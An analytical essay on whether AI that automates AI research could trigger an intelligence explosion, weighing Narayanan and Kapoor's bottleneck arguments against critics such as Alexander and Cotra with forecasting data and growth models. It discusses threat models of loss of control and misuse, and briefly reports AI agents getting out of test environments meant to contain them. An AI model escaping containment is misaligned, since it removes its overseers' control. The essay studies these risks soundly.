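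The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two examples of why trials might remain slow. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies invented much cheaper manufacturing methods than their Western competitors used, but it took years of experiment, regulatory work and institutional change for these to reshape the industry. In the second, hypothetical example, a person asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and it hires other AI systems to build a data centre, mine the copper and construct a power plant. Trillions of dollars could change hands without a human customer, but the cure would still have to work in human bodies and satisfy human laws.

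Cotra, by contrast, expects AI produced by fully automated research to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including the skills for operating robots, mining and making computer chips. If she is right, the years of trials shrink, and the superhuman researcher soon becomes something close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that their view fails if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade.

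The disagreement is about whether AI that becomes better at AI research also becomes better at learning from few trials. It may well, since learning from less data is a goal of AI research. But some results take time however well the AI learns. Doctors who want to know how many patients are alive five years after a treatment must wait five years, unless they find an earlier sign that they trust as much. Better learning would therefore weaken the diffusion claim less in medicine than in office work, where a trial may take an afternoon.

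This case weakens the safety argument more. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, but here AI is more capable, at least in research. Much of AI research is also software engineering, as Ball's essay points out, and people who are very good at software can use that skill to break into computers. AI could therefore greatly help someone attack a hospital's network even if it were of little use to the hospital's doctors.

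### A small group with a capable model

In the last case, a more capable model lets a small group do mass harm even though few others have adopted it. This requires no particular degree of self-improvement, since an ordinary improvement might be enough. Self-improvement would make such a model arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on risks of this kind in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026). He admired their essay and thought the economic evidence largely supported it. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if their view was wrong, and gave recursive self-improvement as the main reason others think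 it is. He wrote that the first country to achieve it might gain a lasting advantage in power as well as wealth. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. He thought this justified extraordinary government measures, such as restricting what AI companies may release.

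Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in their essay on government intervention, where they concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In their view, the danger of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They propose resilience as the response, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

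Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have searched for software flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time attackers had the advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

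Physical obstacles offer more reassurance about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, which face far fewer of them. Someone who has the information to make a biological weapon still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can make these harder to get, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These requirements slow attackers down as well as everyone else.

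Kapoor and Narayanan also have a strong objection to Thompson's remedy. Models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones gains only a few months. To gain more, a government would have to license models and restrict what researchers may publish, and it might have to do the same for every powerful technology that came later. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the time and money on defence.

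Faster research makes it harder for defenders to prepare. If public models are four months behind the most advanced ones, defenders have four months to prepare for four months' worth of progress. If research doubles in speed and the gap stays the same, they have four months to prepare for eight months' worth at the old pace. AI will also help defenders find and repair flaws, and a large software company may be able to keep up. But a small hospital first has to buy the tools, find someone who can use them, and replace equipment it cannot repair.

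Most resilience measures are changes that institutions have to adopt, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that this kind of diffusion is slow. Slow adoption supports their economic argument but weakens their safety argument. The economic argument is also about the typical user of AI, so a few unusually fast adopters do not affect it much, but they may account for the whole problem of misuse.

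Mass harm of this kind would not strictly refute the claim about control. People would still decide what power AI gets, but some would choose to use it for an attack, so the claim would remain true but would no longer keep people safe. The wider safety argument would then depend on how quickly governments and institutions build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think building them requires only that governments get better at ordinary policymaking, but they describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming.

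## The first reason for doubt: limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would leave most of AI's limits in place, because most of them are external bottlenecks, meaning limits on AI's progress or power that lie outside a system's technical design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they put the argument in a single sentence. Written out in steps, it looks like this:

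1. To become powerful, an AI system needs feedback from real use, deployment by organisations and permission to act.
2. All of these lie outside the system's technical design.
3. Redesigning the system cannot remove the need for them.
4. Self-improvement consists of AI redesigning AI.
5. So self-improvement alone will not lead to superintelligence.

Few people would dispute the second or fourth step. The third is more doubtful than it looks, because something can lie outside a machine and still depend on how the machine works. Petrol stations are outside a car, but a car with a more efficient engine stops at fewer of them. Similarly, a better AI system might need less feedback, or might be so useful that people give it permission sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need the limits to be external and also to stay large however good the design becomes.

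### Capability, power and tools

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the word "intelligence". They think it is badly defined, especially as a way to rank species on a single scale, and that it does not determine AI's effects. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks. Their main example is human history. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

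Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They describe the danger in two steps. Greater capability might bring greater power, and greater power might bring a loss of control. They would prevent the first step, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can, and so work on alignment to make powerful systems safe. An AI system that redesigned itself every night would become more capable, but the redesigns would not give it any more access to bank accounts or laboratories.

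The historical example is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor make it sound. Early humans came to dominate other animals through their own capabilities, by inventing tools and cooperating, without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that AI is entering a world that people already own and police, but then a great deal depends on how well people police it.

Because of the same history, they count tools as part of human ability, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because people are so slow at it that a player with a chess program can hardly do better than accept the program's moves. Narayanan argues in his slides that most tasks aren't like chess. He separates computational limits on human ability from limits of knowledge, and gives medical research as an example of the latter. A medical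 researcher who does not know how a drug will affect patients would not find out by thinking faster. For the few real-world tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

### Learning by doing

If knowledge is often the limit, AI needs a way to acquire more of it. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". The April essay compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produced better data, which produced a better system. AlphaZero took a few hours because it could play against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because, for safety, engineers could make each round of driving only somewhat more ambitious than the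 last.

Narayanan and Kapoor give further reasons why such loops are slow. Much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. The learning may have to happen separately in each industry or even each organisation, because privacy concerns discourage organisations from sharing data with AI companies. New knowledge about people and societies often requires experiments on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, allow AI developers to scale up such experiments rapidly.

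Self-improvement might reduce the number of rounds of trial and correction an AI system needs, but it could not shorten each round. The proponents' reasons are mostly about the length of a round, which depends on regulators, customers and human bodies. Forty rounds of six months take 20 years. If a better learner needed only four rounds, the process would take two years.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander made essentially this objection in July 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He points out that teenagers typically learn to drive within months, and that some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He concludes that self-driving cars took decades because AI has poor data efficiency, meaning it learns little from a given amount of experience. Treating those decades as a speed limit assumes that AI will never become much more data-efficient,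 or at least never more so than people, and he sees no justification for either assumption. He regards social knowledge as a skill like any other. ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day, so a sufficiently good learner might discover a lot about people without formal experiments.

The teenager is a slightly unfair comparison, because a 17-year-old has spent 17 years watching things move and guessing what other people will do. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles made a similar point in a comment on Alexander's post, suggesting that learners may be connecting abilities they already have to new controls. But an AI system could also use abilities it learned elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor give a better answer in the April essay, which warns that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient in every context. Language models can already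 learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. If data efficiency has to be achieved one field at a time, *n* will fall quickly in some fields and hardly at all in others.

Simulation, which Alexander does not discuss, can also reduce the need for real trials. It worked for AlphaZero because the rules of chess are all it takes to simulate the game perfectly. A simulated patient or economy is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it, and trials are often needed to get that knowledge.

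Alexander also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, contracts and training sessions, whereas a doctor can just ask a chatbot. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor counter with a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year. The figures are so far apart that the two surveys must have measured different things or sampled different doctors. Both are too old to show how fast medicine is adopting AI now.

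Alexander's argument does not depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly. The adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The April essay leaves out military AI. AI companies face few barriers to using their own models, and Alexander writes that once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no single moment when AI achieves self-improvement, but he points out that gradual change, such as exponential growth, can still be steep.

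Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that Alexander mostly talks past them, and they declined to reply point by point because they expected to talk past him too. They have a good case on human ability. Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savanna did not push people to the limits of what is possible, but the April essay had already attributed human ability to tools and knowledge, so its argument does not depend on how far evolution went. Their answer on self-improvement is much weaker. They say that it is a crux for him and repeat that a better technical design cannot overcome external bottlenecks, which is the claim he was disputing. They give no reason to expect that AI will keep needing as much data as it does now.

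### AI research as a special case

The external-bottleneck argument fits AI research badly, because nearly every reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow feedback is weaker inside an AI company than in a hospital. A failed experiment usually wastes computing time and hurts nobody. Much of the tacit knowledge belongs to the company's staff, and their code, messages and experimental records are on its computers, so the company does not need another organisation to share them. The experiments are done on models, so society has little reason to ration the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero's games with driving, and a lot of AI research is more like the games.

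AI companies need some things from outside, such as chips, electricity and investors' money. They also need to find out whether a new model is better than the old one, which is harder for some tasks than others. A computer can measure the speed of a program more easily than the quality of legal advice. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people who took the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is little evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises the knowledge that language models are good at retrieving. They believe the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals. If a company's AI improved itself against internal tests, it would get better at those tests, but nobody would know how much better it had become at law until lawyers used it.

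The first step of the argument seems right about AI that is useful across the economy, but mostly wrong about AI that only has to be good at AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since a system that excels only at AI research is not a superintelligence. But if AI that automates its own research also learns to work with fewer real-world trials, as Cotra expects, the third step weakens too. Probably only a bottleneck in AI research itself could prevent this.

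### Who decides how much power AI gets

Unlike the other external limits, permission consists entirely of human decisions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. The parenthesis adds a recommendation, and a limit that depends on people following it can disappear if they stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. But they also describe market pressure to loosen control. If a person has to approve every action, either the approvals become a formality or a less careful competitor wins. They expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, although they think the resulting risks will naturally limit this.

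Alexander's reply gives an example of the market providing little discipline. Shortly before he wrote it, the company behind the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. The company briefly withdrew Grok, then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. A chatbot that answers questions has little power, so carelessness with this one carried little risk. A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments that their developers had expected to contain them. People therefore do not always decide how much power an AI system has. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call that a failure of ordinary security, the kind of engineering they want more of, but then the limit on an AI system's power depends on how good that engineering is.

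AI might also persuade people to remove the barriers. In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the existing evidence for dangerous persuasion is poor. In one study, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

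Even if that prediction is right, it gives no reason to expect many of the barriers to last, because removing a barrier is often in people's interests. Patients who want a new drug do not need an AI system to manipulate them into demanding faster trials. A better reason to expect barriers to last is that many survive even though nearly everyone would gain from their removal. Air traffic control, for example, still uses old technology. To remove a barrier of this kind, a persuasive AI system would have to get many organisations to act together, which is much harder than changing one person's mind.

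### The forecasting prediction

The April essay likewise predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The proponents' safety argument relies partly on the idea that AI has no great advantage over people with tools, and this prediction tests that idea. They make the prediction because they think forecasting has a high "irreducible error", the error that remains under any method because events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit.

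Alexander agreed that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to put the limit at the human level. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put it at the level of professional pundits in 1980, and at the level of the best individual forecasters in 2010, whom teams with better tools later surpassed. He conceded in a footnote that the limit could be anywhere, including the level people had already reached.

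AI was far behind when the essay came out. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots, and compares them with professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a bot is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with added software that guides it through a long research process. Alexander, who writes that blog, asked one whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes and after five put the chance at 7%, partly because clinical trials, regulatory approval and public adoption would take time.

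*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the performance of a team of the ten best bots with that of a team of ten professionals. In the table, a score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
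| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The spring result was also close, but Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be modestly better. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. They took six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

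Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI system had won the cup before. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head competition. A forecaster who works with one of the AI firms wrote it while the contest was still under way.

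By July, AI had also matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a separate set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched its superforecasters in work for clients, though the company admits that the sample is small. It also makes the fair objection that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

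The prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, has held so far. Matching trained people is not the same as outperforming them, one cup does not show a lasting advantage, and these contests include questions on science and technology as well as geopolitics. But the bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, and in February Metaculus projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. Anyone who was confident in the prediction in April 2025 should be less confident now.

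Both sides should also have expected a tie in 2026 once AI began to catch up. If people are close to the limit, AI will match them and stop there, but even if they are not, it has to match them before it can surpass them. The improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish between these possibilities, so results from the next year or two matter more than those from the past year or two.

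Further results may not settle where the limit is, either. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticises the usual division of error into reducible and irreducible parts. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, Yan's institution, Yan and Rahal argue that in open and changing systems, nobody can know whether a prediction could be improved unless it is already perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, as they write in the guide that the irreducible error is not fixed and that better polling, for example, would lower it. But the more the irreducible error can change, the harder it is to say that people are near it.

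Much also depends on the word "meaningfully". In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best human forecasters, but the gains he has in mind are modest. He imagines that a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens. From three rough analogies, including how far chess programs have moved ahead of grandmasters, he estimates that the best possible AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. Even the smallest of these improvements would be meaningful to a hedge fund, but a minister deciding whether to prepare for a war might not notice it.

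The prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and later that forecasting is not like chess, because well-trained teams with fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible. Yet AI appears to have drawn level with human forecasters because of its speed. Telling the Future describes speed as AI's main advantage, because a model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, but AI can do that analysis.

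Human forecasters also use AI. If tools count as part of human ability, AI can never outperform people, because a person with the same AI system can always copy its forecast. The prediction avoids this problem by allowing people only simple automated tools. A more revealing test would be whether a person can still improve on the AI system's forecast, since the proponents themselves say that a person hardly can in chess.

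These contests also bear on the need for real-world feedback, because in forecasting, at least, old records can replace years of new experience. Forecasters normally have to wait for an event to learn whether they were right, but bot developers avoid much of the wait by using past events. They give a bot only the information that was available before the event, look at its forecast, change its instructions and run the same question again. People cannot practise like this, as the Hindustan Times points out, because they cannot wipe their memories.

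But records contain only what happened, not what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year ago on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another, and found it significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In November 2026, experts there still thought that AI was behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. An AI system planning to change the world would need good answers to such questions, and trying the policy and waiting may be the only way to answer many of them.

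## The second reason for doubt: limits inside AI research

Parts of AI research may stay slow even after AI has taken over the rest, although an AI company can experiment on its own models without waiting for patients or regulators. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone*, doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit. They name three bottlenecks: computing power and its cost, data that comes only from contact with people and the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas and ignoring the ones that lead to breakthroughs. They list these in a single sentence without estimating how much any of them would slow research, and this is the part of their case where they say they could be wrong.

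### How a bottleneck moves

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Work that AI can take over, such as writing code and analysing results, fills 80 of them, and something AI cannot speed up fills the other 20. If AI does its share ten times faster, the 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

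1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The 20 slow days, originally a fifth of the project, now make up about 70% of it, and the work done in them has replaced coding as the bottleneck. Making AI another ten times faster at its share would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) generalises this arithmetic in an economic model. In the model, the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly a shortage of one task holds back the others. The 100-day project is the strictest case, in which nothing makes up for the slow task. In a milder case, a team can partly compensate, for instance by analysing its results more thoroughly when it can't run more experiments. If the model's bottleneck parameter is −1, the same 80% and the same tenfold improvement make research 4.9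 times faster, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 25. The speedup is still limited, but the limit depends on the bottleneck parameter, which nobody has measured well.

Jones also calculates that if AI accounts for 30% of a research budget, making it 1% more productive raises the rate of progress by about 0.3%. As AI improves at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks take up less of the budget, so each further improvement speeds up progress by less. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but only while the set of tasks stays fixed.

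Their critics expect the set of tasks that AI can do to grow. In the strict case, the ceiling on the speedup is one divided by the share of work that AI cannot do, so it is 5 when that share is 20%, 10 when it is 10%, and 100 when it is 1%. Full automation removes this ceiling because no human step remains to wait for, and research then goes as fast as AI can do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that every advance in AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The ceiling therefore rises as AI improves, and if it rises fast enough, the loop can accelerate.

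That model deliberately leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which its author calls an important restriction. The omission matters because the 20 slow days may be the time a computer takes to run an experiment. If so, the company could replace every researcher and still wait 20 days.

### Computing power or researchers

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, so that a company had 900 times as much labour while its computing power grew at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most thought the main limit would be the time experiments take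 to run, and one said that researchers already had to wait for computers to become available.

Forethought surveyed only five people, found through its own contacts, who probably expect faster progress than most researchers do. They also made their guesses before AI agents could do much research. Still, people who had run such experiments thought multiplying labour by 900 would multiply progress by 20 at most.

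*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the dispute in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which economists use to measure how well labour can stand in for computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with enough researchers can manage without more computers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. The table shows how multiplying labour by 900 affects total research effort when computing power stays the same and the two start with equal weight.

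| σ | Research effort rises by a factor of | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | about 500 |
| 1 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 240 | none |

If progress is proportional to research effort, guesses of 2 to 20 correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, which means all five researchers were treating labour and computing power as complements, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. But a σ below 1 is not enough. At 0.5, computing power replaces the human step as a tight limit, while at 0.9 research could become hundreds of times faster before reaching the limit.

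The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested many ways to get more out of the same computers. AI could constantly monitor every experiment and stop failing ones early. It could also remove subtle bugs and catch experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question. One researcher thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so a company might gain a lot by running more of that kind. Some useful work needs little computing power, such as writing better prompts and the software that guides a model through a task.

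Others were less hopeful. One said that many people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could be at it. Small experiments can also give misleading results. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a company that tested the method only on small models might have dropped it.

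Whether small experiments are good enough matters more as software improves. If they are, doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which eases the bottleneck on further progress. If a convincing experiment has to use a fixed share of the computing power used for the newest model, better algorithms make each experiment more capable but don't let researchers run more of them. The elasticity therefore depends partly on how well results carry over from small models to large ones, and it could differ between research problems.

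A company could also buy more computers. One interviewee expected AI companies to use some of their AI workers to earn money elsewhere and spend it on computing power. But chips and data centres take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software for this reason and presents preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

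The two inputs are hard to separate because AI companies have been increasing both. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, when METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, some sceptics replied that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan says he doubts cost will matter for long if someone builds an agent that is reliable but expensive. He also says he has seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could make agents reliable without new innovations. This suggests a shortage of ideas rather than of computing power, which is closer to the point about herding.

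### Data for AI research

The need for real-world data limits AI research less than it limits what AI can do in hospitals and courts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains how companies make training data where a computer can check the answers. A model can write many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose solutions prove correct, and the next model can train on them. Companies also build virtual environments in which a model can try a task an enormous number of times and earn points for success. People who expect fast progress think AI research is the easiest place to make training data in these ways, because computers can check programs and the experts already work at the company.

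Like Cotra, they also expect automated researchers to produce AI that learns from far less data. According to Transformer, this will probably take new paradigms, not just more of the same training. If so, data becomes a bottleneck again unless someone comes up with a new paradigm, which rarely happens.

Some of the data that AI research needs is scarce too. A company can test a program in seconds, but it learns whether a research direction was worth a year of effort only by pursuing it. Companies also do few full-sized training runs, so they have few examples of which small-scale successes still worked at full scale. An AI system might become an excellent programmer by learning from checkable problems, but have much less data for learning research taste.

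One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that in fields limited by physical data, such as robotics and fusion research, the best use of abundant AI labour might be to design laboratories that give faster feedback.

### More research without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the point about herding in *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay about science as a whole. They distinguish production (papers and other output) from progress (breakthroughs in understanding). Scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, and research spending by the seven largest funding countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Yet by the available measures, progress has stayed constant or slowed.

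Progress has no direct measure, so Narayanan and Kapoor collect several indirect ones. In one survey of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, scientists judged the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding and staff. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared within the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only half had. Economists have found that each researcher contributes less than before to faster computer chips, higher crop yields and longer lives. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all these measures have flaws. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not rate as disruptive on a popular measure of how disruptive papers are. There is strong evidence that progress has slowed relative to the effort behind it, but weaker evidence that it has slowed in absolute terms.

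The usual explanation for slow scientific progress is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor find this unconvincing, because people have often declared a field finished just before a revolution in it, as with physics in the 1890s, and new tools keep opening new fields. They put more weight on the overproduction of papers. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so as the number grows, scientists focus on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities add to the problem by rewarding long lists of safe publications. If this is why progress is slow, using AI to write more papers would not speed it up, because scientists would still have limited time to read them.

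AI may also introduce many errors into science. Machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI. And AI can make accurate predictions from a bad theory, just as astronomers once predicted the motions of the planets quite well using a model with the Earth at the centre. A scientist satisfied with the predictions has less reason to look for a better theory.

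Much of this applies poorly to an AI company. Its researchers do not need to publish to keep their jobs, and a method that cuts the cost of training by a third is hard to ignore, even if its inventor is little known. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that industry is decades ahead of academic science in software engineering, because firms lose customers when their programs fail. Attention would also be less scarce, because AI researchers could read every report in the company, which no human employee can do.

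The danger of herding remains, and AI could make it worse. Trammell (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to overcome this eventually, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain. Until then, a company running a million AI researchers may have far fewer than a million independent opinions about what to try.

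### The condition for an accelerating loop

Whether bottlenecks of this kind stop an intelligence explosion depends on how strong they are compared with the feedback. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *I* be research effort. Economists often use an equation of the form

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *I*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*),

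where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, *I* grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *I* gives

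growth rate of *A* = *c'* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *c'* is another constant. The growth rate rises as *A* rises only if *λ* is larger than *β*, or in other words if *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies enough new effort to pay for more than one further doubling.

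Every doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3½ months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6½ years | 30 years |

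Small differences in *λ* therefore lead to very different futures. But the same ratio can produce sharper or milder acceleration. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow scientific progress to overproduction, which in the equation is a reason to expect a low *λ*. They reject the explanation that easy discoveries run out, which would be a reason to expect a high *β*. Either would weaken the loop, but a company can raise *λ* by organising its research better, whereas it can do little about *β* if the remaining ideas really are harder to find. Their explanation therefore leaves more room for an intelligence explosion than the one they reject.

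A limited supply of computing power would make it harder for the loop to accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research in general as a mixture of thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. If the physical inputs stay fixed, *λ* is in effect multiplied by 0.7, so the ratio of *λ* to *β* has to exceed about 1.43 before the loop accelerates. A loop with *λ* at 1.2 and *β* at 1 would then fade. The weight might be lower in an AI company, where computers take up much of the budget. The limit would matter less if better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

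The time each round takes is a further limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "generation time" for the interval between one AI system and the improved successor it helps to build. In the equation, a ratio above 1 implies infinite efficiency by a certain date. The paper proves that this cannot happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large each improvement is. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, efficiency cannot become infinite by any date.

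Even so, twelve monthly rounds that each doubled efficiency would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year, and growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The same paper also notes that the standard equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A company could use its research to make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper, so the equation may underestimate how far self-improvement could go.

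### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers usually estimate returns to research by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort behind them has grown. If the algorithms improved faster, the ratio is above 1. Trammell considers such estimates informative and still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. But companies also bought more computing power while they hired more researchers. If much of the improvement came from the extra experiments this computing power allowed, the historical ratio overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of computers.

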